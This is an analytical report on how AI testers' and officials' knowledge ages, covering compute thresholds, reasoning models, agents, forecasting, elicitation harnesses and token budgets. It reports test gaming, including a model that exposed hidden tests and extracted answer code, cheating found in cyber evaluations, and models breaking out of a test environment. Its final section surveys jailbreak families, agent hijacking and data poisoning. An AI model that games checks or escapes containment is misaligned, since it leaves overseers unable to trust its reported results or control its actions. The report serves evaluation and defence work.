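An older way to judge how quickly a field moves is to measure the age of the work its researchers cite. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 papers in 15 fields, all posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. In the four AI fields, the average age of a reference fell from more than 12 years to less than seven. It hardly changed in the rest of computer science, and it rose from about 15 years to 17 in the branch of mathematics examined.

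Other researchers had called this decline "citation amnesia", meaning the forgetting of older work. Nguyen and Eger object that recent references are normal in a fast-moving field. New results replace old ones sooner, so authors have less reason to cite the old ones. The number of AI papers in their data also grew from about 3,000 in 2013 to more than 37,000 in 2022, so authors had far more recent work than older work to cite.

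Wahle, Ruas and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). In a sample from a database of about 240 million papers, they found that researchers in many fields, including psychology and linguistics, had begun to cite older work less. When they adjusted for the growing number of papers, the decline for language-processing research shrank only from 12.8% to 10.4%. But their adjustment divides the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers. A growing field therefore gets a lower result even if the age of its references stays the same, so the adjustment can't rule out growth as the cause. The decline in slower fields is better evidence of a cause other than the speed of AI research.

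More recent figures come from Gehrmann (2025), *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, which compared papers on three ways to judge the output of AI models, a subject close to what testers do. In papers from 2025, the average reference was 5.0 years old in work on evaluation metrics, 3.8 in work on language models that grade other models' answers, and 3.6 in work on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can train a model on the scores. The samples came from keyword searches and were small, with at most 300 papers a year on each subject and only 43 on grading by language models in 2025.

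Gehrmann also found a case in which researchers had overlooked a useful older method. They had built a new test for reward models and concluded that hard translations called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann ran one that was three years old and much smaller than the leading models. It beat them at judging translations from English into Chinese and came within a point of the best at judging those from English into German, though it did clearly worse on translations into English. Researchers can therefore forget methods that work, even if Nguyen and Eger are right that recent references reflect a fast-moving field.

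For a tester, the dates of a paper's references are therefore a poor guide to the age of its evidence. A paper can cite last month's work and still report an experiment on a model from two years ago. An up-to-date test may also appear in a paper with old references because it uses a well-tried method.

### From papers to people

These researchers all studied published papers. None of them tested or surveyed government staff, whose knowledge may be newer or older than the papers they read. At the British and American institutes, staff who test a model before its release know about it before the first outside paper can appear. The published record is further behind their work than the gaps above suggest, because Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers only with models that the public could use. Officials who write advice but never run tests don't get this early access. If they rely on journals,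 the publication delay is a fair estimate of the minimum they are behind, and they may be further behind if they haven't read anything lately.

An institute could measure more directly how current its own staff's knowledge is. Before the institute tests a new model, each person would write down the score she expects it to get on each task. The institute would then compare her predictions with earlier models' scores on the same tasks. If her predictions usually match the scores of the best model from nine months ago, her picture of what models can do is about nine months old. The comparison would need many tasks, because anyone can guess wrong about one. It would not show whether she can build a harness or find a jailbreak. Institutes that already test each major model could collect the predictions at almost no extra cost.

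## How changes in the way models are built overturned what experts knew

A tester's predictions about the next model depend on what she thinks makes models better. Developers have changed their methods twice since 2024, and each change surprised people whose predictions had been right until then. From September 2024, developers made much of their progress with reasoning models instead of ever larger pretraining runs. In 2025 and 2026, they moved from models that answer questions to agents that carry out whole tasks.

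### From larger pretraining to reasoning models

In the summer of 2024, a well-informed official would have expected the best new model to come from the largest pretraining run. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model predictably gets better at predicting text as its developer adds data and computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this suited governments because officials could roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. The largest runs also needed so many advanced chips that only a few companies could afford them, and a government could find those companies by tracking the chips.

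The technical change came in post-training, the later stages of training. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They then learned to put far more computation into post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining computation to about a tenth without losing performance. In its example, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now take $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the saving varies between tests.

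Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute (the computation used to train a model) as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

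The rule that the largest training run produces the best model no longer held. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply compute by about 56 over the same period. Officials could also no longer assume that rivals would take a long time to match a breakthrough, since the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within a few months. Test scores had become harder to interpret too, because they now depended partly on how much computation the testers allowed for each answer.

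Some experts replaced the old rule with another that was probably wrong too. In late 2024 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, and several eminent researchers predicted that progress through pretraining would end because text was running out. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, checked this against eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months. The releases were so close together that most of the difference in their scores had to come from computation rather than better training methods. GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored at least as well as the Llama trend predicted.

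The result may not hold for other companies' models, but it suggests that larger pretraining still worked and had only become a poor use of additional money. Epoch AI took a similar view in September 2025 and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. An official who read in 2024 that pretraining was finished, and did not follow later work, may have been out of date again within a year.

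### Training compute as a legal threshold

By then governments had written the old rule into law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025.

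Reasoning methods weaken the link between training compute and a model's abilities. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and a hundredth of that for post-training, for a total of about twice the EU threshold. If Epoch AI's tenfold saving holds, the developer can now reach the same performance with 2 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The total is then 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold.

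The computation a model uses to answer, called inference, weakens the link further. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times as much computation per answer. This wouldn't work with every model, since one at GPT-4's level may be unable to make good use of so much extra computation. Cost is also a limit. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one with 10,000 times the computation costs $100, which is too much for casual misuse but not for a single well-funded attack.

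*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of both kinds of computation, each with a weight. A simple version is:

score = log₁₀ T + w · log₁₀ I

Here T is the number of training operations, I is the computation the model uses per answer as a multiple of the usual amount, and w is the value of a tenfold increase in I relative to a tenfold increase in T. In the example above, four tenfold increases in computation per answer made up for three in training, so w is 0.75 and the score is 24 + 0.75 × 4 = 27. The paper describes the measure as imperfect. A regulator would also find it hard to apply in advance, because users choose I after release, while the developer has to notify the AI Office during training.

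*Beyond Training* (2026) lists several other ways developers can stay under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of old ones. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the computation that trained the large one. The Act counts "cumulative compute" used for training, a phrase Caputo thinks officials would have to stretch quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. That is true of computation done when a model is used, but post-training is training in the ordinary sense.

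Watching a company's total computing doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to training runs or answering users. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and development computing at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. An official who saw that growth would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to be the largest model yet.

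A compute threshold is still worth keeping as a first filter, because a company can estimate the size of a run before it starts, when there is no finished model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues governments should be able to pause AI development, cites this early warning and the objectivity of a number as advantages. It notes that the Commission can change the EU figure without a full vote of the European Parliament, and that test results can show where to set it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as an initial way to select models for closer evaluation. Even *Beyond Training*, which criticizes existing thresholds for ignoring inference, supports keeping them as a pre-screen.

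Training compute may also become somewhat more informative again. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would noticeably raise the total.

The filter can miss a dangerous model or catch too many harmless ones. The Act lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold, but someone at the AI Office has to notice the model first. By April 2026, catching too many had become the more immediate worry. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing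 so.

The Commission's research arm had published a study of the thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), and the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A threshold saves expert time only if someone with current knowledge keeps updating it. If 40 models exceeded the threshold, the AI Office's safety unit would have less than one person for each.

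### From answers to agents

At the start of 2025 the same official could still think of a model as answering a person, who then decides what to do. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar view in the EU AI Act, which is based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when a company releases it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that people in defined roles are responsible for it.

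Accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to how well an agent will perform, because an agent may take hundreds of steps in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the agent would complete the task about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation is rough, but it helps explain how a small improvement could make an unreliable agent useful.

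In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, its model Claude ran a small vending business in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and chose drinks people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. It also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as chief executive, and the business did much better. The same system was then used at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

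Little money was involved, but the experiment undermined the rule that a good result in one setting predicts behaviour in another. The Wall Street Journal's staff made different requests of the agent and tried different tricks on it, and its success depended on these as well as on the model.

Officials had also relied on a person to check the output before it took effect. The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that anyone can follow an agent's actions closely enough in real time to do this. Stopping an agent doesn't undo an email or payment it has already sent, and there may be no safe earlier state to return to.

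Sorting systems by their intended use became harder too. During a lawsuit, a legal agent that analyses leases might do work close to weighing evidence for a court, which could put it in the high-risk class. But classification was already difficult before agents. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

Agents also make compute thresholds less useful, because much of the danger depends on the tools and permissions a model receives after training. California and New York have passed laws that place duties on large developers instead of on particular models. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a partial solution because it would miss a highly capable agent from a small company. Their legal analysis doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, but one serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of their test environment.

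### How experts' forecasts fared

Forecasts give a rough check on whether experts had kept up with these changes. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert forecast.

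GPT-5.2 achieved this score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problems change, and scores may be lower on a later set, but the institute will count at least 33% as the outcome. A reader's comment below the article adds that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to that total. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts were wrong about the score, but the score is weaker evidence of a large jump in ability than it appears.

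A forecast can be wrong because it starts from outdated information or because the forecaster misjudges the speed of change. Here the leading models had each solved one problem in 15, or about 7%, so an expert who forecast 14% expected the score to double. The median expert may well have known the latest score but underestimated how quickly the models would improve.

One forecast of company revenue can be used to roughly separate the error caused by outdated information from the error in predicting growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and their median forecast was $16 billion. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion.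 The same growth rate applied to that figure would have given $21.8 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. By this reckoning, the outdated starting figure explains about 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

The same forecasters did well on most tests of AI models. They were mainly readers of an AI newsletter and followers of its publisher on social media. Of the 73% who had worked or studied in AI, most had five years' experience or less.

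| Test | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The respondents' largest miss was in cybersecurity. Some had misjudged companies rather than models, assuming that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Government testers work mainly on these subjects, so being right about AI progress in general would not have been enough for them.

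Older forecasts missed by more. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 2.3%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Reasoning models did not exist in 2022, so this error is little evidence that the forecasters had neglected current research.

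The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 shows how quickly a reasonable forecast can go out of date. The institute asked about the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model could complete 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was 84% of the increase experts had expected for the whole year. Their forecast for December may still prove right, but anyone planning tests around the 1.5-hour figure had to start again within three weeks.

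### What lasted

None of this made statistics obsolete. A tester does not need to know about GPT-5.2 to see that one problem in a set of 15 is worth almost seven percentage points. Simple forecasting methods also remained useful. On 38 questions about AI, energy, weapons and other subjects in the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a calculation that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favoured the calculation, and it could not have predicted a new training method. Extending the trend still gives a good first estimate for a unit with no inside information.

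Knowledge of experimental design also stayed useful. The comparison of the eight Llama models worked because they were released so close together that they differed mainly in computation. A student decades ago could have learned to look for such a comparison, and it gave a better answer about pretraining than many reports from people close to the laboratories.

Knowing the basics of neural networks lost less value than the headlines implied. Reinforcement learning is much older than reasoning models, so someone who had studied it could understand the new method quickly. They would also have known that a model learns best where software can check its answers. Caputo suggests this is a likely reason the first reasoning models improved more at coding than at writing.

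Security reasoning became more useful once AI models began working as agents. Security engineers have long asked what an intruder could reach after taking over a program, and they limit the program's access accordingly. The same question applies to an agent that has a company's email account and a payment card.

### Generalists or agent specialists

These cases support hiring people for lasting skills ahead of recent laboratory experience, though nobody has compared the work of testers hired for one with that of testers hired for the other. Someone who joined from a leading laboratory in mid-2024 would have brought first-hand knowledge of large pretraining runs just before post-training became the better investment. Caputo wants regulators to forecast how the technology could change, and to follow the main methods of progress where there are too many companies to watch one by one. His advice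 also favours broad training, since someone who knows only the current method would struggle to recognise the next one.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, and that people who can evaluate agents are even scarcer than other AI specialists because the field is so new. METR offers its technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, far more than the AI Office or UK AISI pays. Even a unit with excellent statisticians could run a well-designed experiment on a harness that doesn't work if nobody there had built an agent.

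The specialists' case is also weaker because the field is so new. Agents came into wide use only in 2025 and 2026, so most experts in them must have learned within the past few years, coming from some other part of computing. A government can train its own staff the same way if they get enough practice, but it has to wait while they learn.

The choice between a specialist and a generalist also depends on how long the new employee will stay. In an invented example, a specialist arrives with knowledge worth 100 points, of which 40 are durable and 60 have a half-life of 18 months. A generalist arrives with 70 points, of which 60 are durable and ten have that same half-life. If neither learned anything more, the specialist would stay ahead for about two years. In practice both would learn on the job, but the example suggests hiring specialists for urgent work and short appointments, and generalists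 for permanent posts. At METR's rates of pay, a government unit could afford only a few specialists, and it would need them most in the team that builds the harnesses.

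## How the skill of drawing out a model's abilities goes out of date

Elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, involves more than building a harness. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that people can raise a model's capability without retraining it. In July 2025, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cited research that estimated the gain as equivalent to using five to twenty times as much training compute. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A tester who has learned to draw out one model's abilities may therefore have to relearn part of the job for the next.

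### The choices a tester makes

With a chat model, which simply answers the user, much of a tester's skill lay in wording the instructions. Asking the model to split a problem into parts or work through it step by step could improve the answer. Reasoning models learn to do this in training, so asking probably helps less. An agent needs different instructions, covering what it may access or change, how to submit its work and what counts as breaking the rules.

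Next she chooses the tools. She could test a chat model with a list of questions, but an agent may need a command line, a programming language or the internet, and she has to check that it uses them. Elaborate harnesses used to make a large difference. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared the best outside harness with a basic one on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. In late 2024 the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the advantage has since shrunk. UK AISI couldn't tell whether newer models need less help, the test had become too easy, or harness builders hadn't yet caught up.

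The harness also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A conversation usually fits, but an agent that works for hours fills the window. The harness must then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Reasoning models also write private reasoning before each step, which the harness can keep for later steps or discard.

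The tester then decides how many attempts to allow, and whether the model makes them separately or within one long run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same budget. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests. On a set of only 12 mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who still relies on many short attempts could now get a lower score than a colleague who runs one long one.

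Each attempt has a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The limit is usually about 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but may be 16 million for an agent that repairs software.

Testers can also train the model further on examples of the task, if their access allows it. UK AISI wrote in its December report that it often could not do this with the models companies gave it, so it might be underestimating what those models could do.

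Finally, the tester reads the transcripts and corrects whatever held the model back. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) covers 6,390 attempts at 71 cyber tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several gave up on difficult tasks, and two often failed to use a tool although the instructions required one on every turn. All of these count as failures in a pass rate, but none shows that the model lacked the ability. Many of these transcripts were as long as a novel, so reading them takes far longer than the minutes it takes to read a chat model's answer.

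### How the usual token budget became too small

A modest token budget used to be a sound choice because older agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), this seems to have stopped being true for leading models in November 2025. UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran part of their private cyber tests on models released before and during that month. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction so that the agents could keep going.

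Newer models made better use of the larger budgets. The agents did not solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled, so each gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. UK AISI had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

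Each attempt cost less than $60, and the average was about $10. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100, which even a small unit could afford. But to spend the money well, the unit would need someone who knew that the old limit no longer worked.

McFadyen and colleagues examined whether larger budgets also help outside cybersecurity. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same harness and gave each ten attempts at every task. In half the attempts, the harness gave the model feedback on whether its answer was right. The table shows the gain over the usual budget, averaged across both kinds of attempt.

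| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

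The FrontierMath result comes from the same 12 problems, with a spread of 11 points either way. Budgets still matter on the two software tests, where the gains were small because testers already allowed a lot of tokens. Performance on those tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026).

UK AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. This explanation should stay useful for longer than any particular limit. In the cyber tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and the latest ones scored even higher with more than 100 million, so the limit UK AISI introduced to correct the old one may already be too low.

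### What a tester with last year's set-up reports

Suppose a tester wants to find the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that a leading model completes 80% of the time. She limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task, as UK AISI did for its published trend. Based on UK AISI's figures, she would report about two hours with this limit and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million tokens. If her government applied stricter rules to models above eight hours, the two-hour result would wrongly place this model well below the threshold.

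UK AISI had estimated that this measure doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller token limit. Going from two hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so if she kept that limit and the trend held, she would not measure 14 hours until about 13 months later. She would also underestimate the speed of progress. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because longer tasks need more tokens and a low limit cuts them off first.

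Both figures in this comparison are rough. In May the longest task in UK AISI's set took a human 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. Two of the strongest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were solving nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so the two-hour figure looks low for them.

Now suppose she raises the limit to 50 million tokens but keeps last year's harness, which has no compaction and stops when the 200,000-token context window is full. Suppose also that each turn adds 2,000 tokens and that the model rereads everything so far on every turn. The window is full after 100 turns, when the model has used 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, leaving about 40 million unused. Her results stop improving at about 10 million tokens, and she wrongly concludes that the model has reached its limit, when in fact the harness stopped because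 the window was full.

### One model in two harnesses

Memory also made a large difference to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score with each of two harnesses, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning between steps and compacts long histories.

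| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. Scores differed between the two harnesses by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

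OpenAI had found the cause in July, with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

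ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because the standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A government tester who wants to know the most a model can do needs the second kind, but she can't compare it with an older score from the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score, and news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison too. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

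### When the model cheats

People who test agents also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

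| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Scoring the cheating as failure assumes the model could not do a task that it might have completed honestly, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead used the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

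A more experienced tester might have reduced the problem beforehand through the harness's instructions and the exact wording of the task, which METR believes affect how often a model cheats. She could not have removed it by choosing the right row of the table.

### Results that ordinary users can't get

Heavy tuning can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's abilities. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. Someone who asks a hard question because they don't know the answer can't give that feedback, and may not recognise the right answer among many wrong ones. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without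 feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

The generous method is more realistic for cyber-attacks, because an intruder can see whether a break-in worked. The large budgets are also realistic, since many people could pay $10 for an attempt. Custom tools are harder to judge. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run its own programs. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

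However, a plain harness is sometimes further from everyday use. OpenAI says ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, keep the model's reasoning and use compaction, so the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness gave the model less help than an ordinary customer gets. A tester therefore needs to know how people currently use a model as well as what an expert can get it to do. UK AISI's protocol recommends considering the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. Separate results for an ordinary user and a well-funded attacker would be more useful to officials than one score for both.

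### Checklists, shared harnesses and automation

A written protocol preserves some of this knowledge when people leave. METR (2024) included elicitation guidelines in an example protocol for testing risks from autonomous systems. UK AISI's 2025 checklist for researchers includes running a pilot study, choosing a proper baseline, trying all the prompting techniques that might help, and reporting failures as well as successes. UK AISI left the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that staff revise as they learn.

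Four months after UK AISI published the checklist, the usual token limits began to fail in cyber tests. A protocol that named one of those limits would have gone out of date, while an instruction to keep raising the limit until the score stops rising would still have applied. UK AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. But that instruction would have misled the tester whose harness stopped at 10 million tokens, unless she also read the transcripts and saw why the attempts had ended.

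Most teams build their harnesses from scratch and rarely document them, according to UK AISI, which has published parts of its own, including its Inspect software. Shared harnesses save work, but any mistake in them spreads to everyone who uses them. ARC Prize's harness was deliberately generic, and the company that had trained the model traced the low scores to two settings. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness. Outside testers need this kind of help but can't rely on it completely, because a company that wants a high score on puzzle games may be slower to mention a setting that makes its model better at cyber-attacks.

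AI models already do some of the transcript reading. CAISI had too many transcripts to check by hand, so it built a system of AI reviewers to search them for cheating, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. UK AISI advises testers to check a sample of such a system's findings themselves, and to have several people do so when the question is a matter of judgement. Checking only a sample saves most of the reading time, but the checkers still have to be able to recognise cheating.

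Models may also take over some of the tuning. In ARC Prize's third harness, Astra wrote its own planners, search programs and notes for each game. A harness builder would otherwise do this kind of work by hand, so that skill may lose value quickly. But an agent that tunes a test to raise the score could do so by making cheating easier, so a person would still have to decide which methods to allow. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

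Someone also has to notice when a result looks wrong. OpenAI's staff investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding mathematical problems but could hardly play simple puzzle games. A tester who had never worked with the model would have had little reason to doubt its score of 7.8%.

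## How knowledge of attacks on AI models goes out of date

Elicitation methods go out of date because models change, and attacks on safeguards also go out of date because developers study them and try to block them. A tester who reports a weakness to a model's developer therefore helps make her own knowledge obsolete. The same attack may still work on another developer's model, though, so she usually still needs to know it.

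### The main classes of attack

The agent security team at CAISSI assesses risks including jailbreaks, agent hijacking and data poisoning. Jailbreaks grew out of earlier work on language models. According to *Active Attacks* (2025), researchers were trying by hand to provoke models into harmful output by 2019, and began using one model to attack another in 2022. Early jailbreaks relied on role play and hand-written templates. *AutoRISE* (2026) lists seven families of jailbreak from papers published in 2023 and 2024, including invented personas, encoded text, persuasion and gradual escalation over a conversation. Users may have found some of these before researchers wrote about them.

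The catalogue entry for NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection. The paper NIST cites for this idea dates from February 2023, about two years before agents came into wide use. Researchers at ETH Zurich built a test for agent hijacking, AgentDojo, in 2024, and CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* followed in January 2025. Knowledge gained from the 2023 paper became more useful as companies gave their models email accounts and payment cards.

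In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Researchers were already testing it on spam filters in the 2000s, but in October 2025 UK AISI published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute which suggested that poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, called it the largest study of backdoors so far. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data.

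A tester's knowledge of these classes should last much longer than her knowledge of particular techniques. Some of the defences are also old. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) says that organisations protect agents partly with established cybersecurity practices.

### What happens after someone publishes an attack

Once a jailbreak is public, developers can train their models to refuse it or add a separate filter that catches it. The jailbreak then fails on models with these defences but still works on others. Attackers look for new jailbreaks, which developers can block in turn. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks.

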